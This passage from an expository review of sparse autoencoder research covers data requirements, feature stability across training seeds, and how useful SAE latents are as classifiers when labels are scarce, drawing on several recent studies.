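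Researchers have also applied SAEs to embeddings of satellite data, where concepts overlap in space. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, that represent each 10-metre pixel of the Earth's land surface as a vector. They compared the SAE latents with published maps of things like water, cropland and tree cover, sorted into 20 groups. On AlphaEarth, a typical raw dimension was related to 12 of the groups. Among the SAE latents, 88% were related to at most one group, though most were related to none.

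Benson and colleagues found similar selectivity in a control SAE whose dictionary consisted of fixed random directions, so that only its encoder could learn. This kind of selectivity follows from having few active latents, whether or not their directions mean anything, so it is not enough to show successful separation. The learned dictionaries reconstructed the embeddings better, leaving only an eighth as much of the variance unexplained on AlphaEarth.

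Benson and colleagues tried to find subtypes within broad land-cover classes and to detect pixels that differ too much from a mapping model's training data. Detecting such pixels could keep a model trained to recognize forest in one region from mislabeling irrigated cropland in another. They judged neither application reliable enough for practical use.

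## How much data separation takes in practice

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs need that much data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The tests covered three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B) and four SAE designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), with 16,384 or 65,536 latents per SAE.

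### Similar reconstructions from different latents

Learning to reconstruct embeddings took little data. Ghosh and colleagues put the reconstructed embeddings back into the language model and measured how well it predicted text, on a scale from 0 (embeddings replaced by zeros) to 1 (original embeddings). A BatchTopK SAE for Gemma, with 16,384 latents and about 80 active per token, scored 0.979 after 5 million training tokens, 0.985 after 25 million and 0.987 after 500 million.

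The latents took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues matched each smaller run to the reference in three steps.

1. Pair the encoder directions of the two SAEs one to one so that the total cosine is as high as possible.
2. Pair the dictionary columns in the same way, independently of step 1.
3. Count a latent as strictly matched if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

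| Strictly matched with the 500-million-token SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Even at 5 million tokens, the two pairings agreed on the partner for 67% of the latents in Gemma's BatchTopK SAE. The paired columns had an average cosine of 0.45, compared with less than 0.1 for random directions. The SAE had therefore learned rough versions of many of the reference's latents, but a rough version can have a different meaning. One poorly aligned pair matched a latent for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions with a latent for mathematical formatting.

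The comparison lacks a second run on 500 million tokens, which would show the highest share one could expect. The runs also probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be an unlikely coincidence among 16,384 or more latents. SAEs with different starting weights might match less often.

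Most other standard tests, such as sparse probing and RAVEL, showed no steady improvement with more data. SAEs can score well on tests like these without learning much. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions were kept close to their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

### More data did not reduce absorption

For ReLU SAEs on Gemma, absorption got worse with more training data. With 65,536 latents and one of the stronger sparsity penalties, the average absorption score rose from 0.29 at 5 million tokens to 0.41 at 50 million and 0.44 at 500 million. Across all the ReLU settings, the reference SAEs scored 0.098 higher than those trained on 5 million tokens. The BatchTopK SAEs showed no statistically significant difference.

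This is unsurprising, since the L1 penalty favors dictionaries with absorption. More training brings an SAE closer to the minimum of its loss, so if that minimum includes absorption, more data of the same kind will not remove it.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing more diverse data with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the embedding farthest from those already chosen. Compared with random selection, this made reconstruction worse. It made latents easier to describe in words in 79% of the comparisons, but it tended to increase absorption. At 50 million tokens, the average increase in absorption on Gemma was 0.054 for ReLU and 0.126 for BatchTopK.

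Part of that increase may come from sparsity. Farthest-point sampling favors long embeddings, and at the smallest budget those it chose were 29% longer than average. A BatchTopK SAE trained on these embeddings with k set to 80 used only about 51 latents per token on ordinary text, and a low L0 makes absorption more likely.

Distance is also a poor way to find texts that contain one of two related features without the other. Suppose two texts each contain 50 features, none of them shared, all with value 1 and perpendicular directions. The texts are 10 apart. If the first text contains both thunder and rain, removing rain reduces the distance to 9.95, so choosing the more distant text would slightly favor the version with both.

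### Under-training that looked like superposition

Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each embedding only once. But with batches of 2,048, one pass through 5 million embeddings takes about 2,400 steps, and 500 million takes about 244,000. If the smaller runs took fewer steps, some of their latents may not have been fully trained.

Unfinished training can be mistaken for a property of the model. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found this while repeating Elhage and colleagues' experiments with small networks. As a check, Bal gave a network 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own perpendicular direction. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features still appeared to be in superposition when each was present on 5% of inputs, and 82% did when each was present on only 1%. After 8,000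 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the error was close to zero.

Bal classified each feature by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of its squared dot products with all the directions, including itself. For directions of length one, this score is 1 if the direction overlaps no other, and ½ for each of two opposite directions. Anything from 0.1 to 0.9 counted as superposition. A leftover cosine of 0.4 with one other direction is enough to produce a false positive, since the score is then 1/1.16, or about 0.86.

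Rare features take more training steps to separate because few batches contain them, so few updates move their directions apart. Overlap between rare features is therefore weak evidence of superposition unless it persists after longer training. If a feature usually appears with another, how quickly the two separate probably depends on how often it appears alone. A feature present on 1% of inputs but alone on only 0.05% could take far longer to separate than you would expect from its overall frequency.

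### The same data with another random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens, shared 42% of their latents by the same strict criterion. SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, shared 30%.

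When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to have a match. Some unmatched latents still had a clear meaning, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single SAE misses features that another run would find. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while greater width or a larger k reduced it.

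Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which latents fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated each latent's probability of having a match in another run, defined as a dictionary column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. The unstable share fell as training data increased from 10 million tokens but leveled off at about 8% by 10 billion.

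Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also responded more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than offset their lower firing rate. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. However, a latent with a small effect on average performance can still matter to someone looking for a rare concept.

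The columns of the unstable latents tended to span the same region of the embedding space in every run, even though the individual columns differed, so these latents were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show how this can happen. They placed 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions confined to a single plane, and made each embedding the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly in every run. They also learned directions related to the shared plane, but a typical latent for the other 20 features reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many different sets of columns can describe points in a plane about equally well, so more training doesn't necessarily favor one of them. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all unstable latents in language models have this cause.

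Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with close neighbors were more likely to be stable, contrary to what they expected and what this example suggests. For every latent in SAEs for Pythia-70M, they averaged the cosines between its column and the ten nearest columns. A classifier given only this average distinguished stable latents from unstable ones with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency.

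Agreement between runs was highest in the most crowded regions, and accidental matches among close neighbors don't fully explain it, because the activations of matched latents from different runs had a median correlation of 0.90. Both studies can be right, since Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions a group of columns spans, while the other study measured how close each column is to its neighbors. The columns of unstable latents span fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, but still effectively about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768, which is enough for individual columns to be far from their neighbors.

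Lim and colleagues also found that stability depends heavily on sparsity and the amount of training data. With k = 64, 15% of the latents they could classify as stable or unstable were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after 1 billion. With k = 256, most latents were dead or nearly dead after 1 billion tokens, and only about 16% of the live ones were stable.

An SAE can have stable latents and still absorb or merge features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, even though that penalty favors absorption. Stability is more useful for detecting failure. When the same researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well.

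### SAE latents when labels are scarce

An SAE learns its directions from large amounts of unlabelled text, so its latents might help when labels are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or an athlete played basketball. Most of the tests used Gemma-2-9B and public SAEs.

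They asked whether SAEs improve on the methods a practitioner would already have:

1. For each task, train five kinds of ordinary classifier on the embeddings, including logistic regression and a small neural network.
2. Choose the classifier with the best score on validation data, and record its AUROC on separate test data.
3. Repeat the selection with SAE probes added to the candidates. An SAE probe is a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differ most between the two classes.
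4. Compare the two test scores.

Choosing on validation data matters because, if researchers try enough SAE probes, one may beat the ordinary classifiers on the test data by luck.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024, and adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any size. The result was the same when they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes also had no average advantage over logistic regression when the researchers randomly changed up to half of the training labels.

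A shortage of labels probably hurts SAE probes twice, because the same few examples are needed both to choose among thousands of latents and to train the classifier. Individual latents can still help. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the language models more often than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels did.

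SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one of eight such tasks, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. The concept and its English wording occurred together in the training examples, and the latent detected the wording.

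Some other studies report better results for SAE probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that these findings need not conflict, since the studies differ in their embeddings, classifiers, choice of latents and baselines. The baseline made a large difference in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments. SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text beat ordinary probes on the final token in 19.6% of datasets, but in only 8.7% when both kinds of probe could use either the final token or the whole text.

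When positive examples are scarce, ordinary probes can also improve by training on more negative examples, which are often plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe to detect spam from 1 to 10 positive examples. For the five best, using 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives, rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised the average AUROC by 0.045. On a test of honesty with 340 negative examples, the gain was 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference to AUROC.

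Negative examples probably also help separate a concept from others that usually occur with it. Ordinary emails contain links and mention money too, so a probe trained on many of them is less likely to treat those features as signs of spam. But on text messages, which the probes had not been trained on, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a low false-alarm rate.

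Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to write more spam. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Multiplying their number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to detect the style of the generated text. Some of the generated messages were also very similar to one another.

### When the mix of data has to change

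More data of the same kind can help a rare feature that has had too few training updates, as Bal's experiment shows. It can also improve a labelled estimate of two features' directions if the features sometimes occur apart, though a pair like salt and pepper requires a large amount of data.

With an unlabelled SAE, by contrast, more data of the same kind does not increase the benefit of separating the pair. In the salt-and-pepper sample, merging the two perpendicular directions added an average error of only 0.00025 per text. That average is the same for ten thousand texts or a billion, as long as the proportions stay the same.

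The average error rises only if a larger share of the texts mention one concept without the other. Copying the few such texts already in the collection would raise that share, but the copies add no new data, so the SAE might learn two latents that still point in inaccurate directions. Adding new texts that mention only one of the concepts avoids that problem.

Labelled data may also need a different mix of examples. In Kantamneni and colleagues' task of distinguishing human text from ChatGPT text, a single latent achieved an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The probes used only the final token, and in this dataset the AI-written texts more often ended in a period, while the human texts more often ended in a space. An ordinary logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation. Adding human texts that end in periods and AI-written texts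 that end in spaces would make this shortcut useless, but adding more examples collected in the same way would not.
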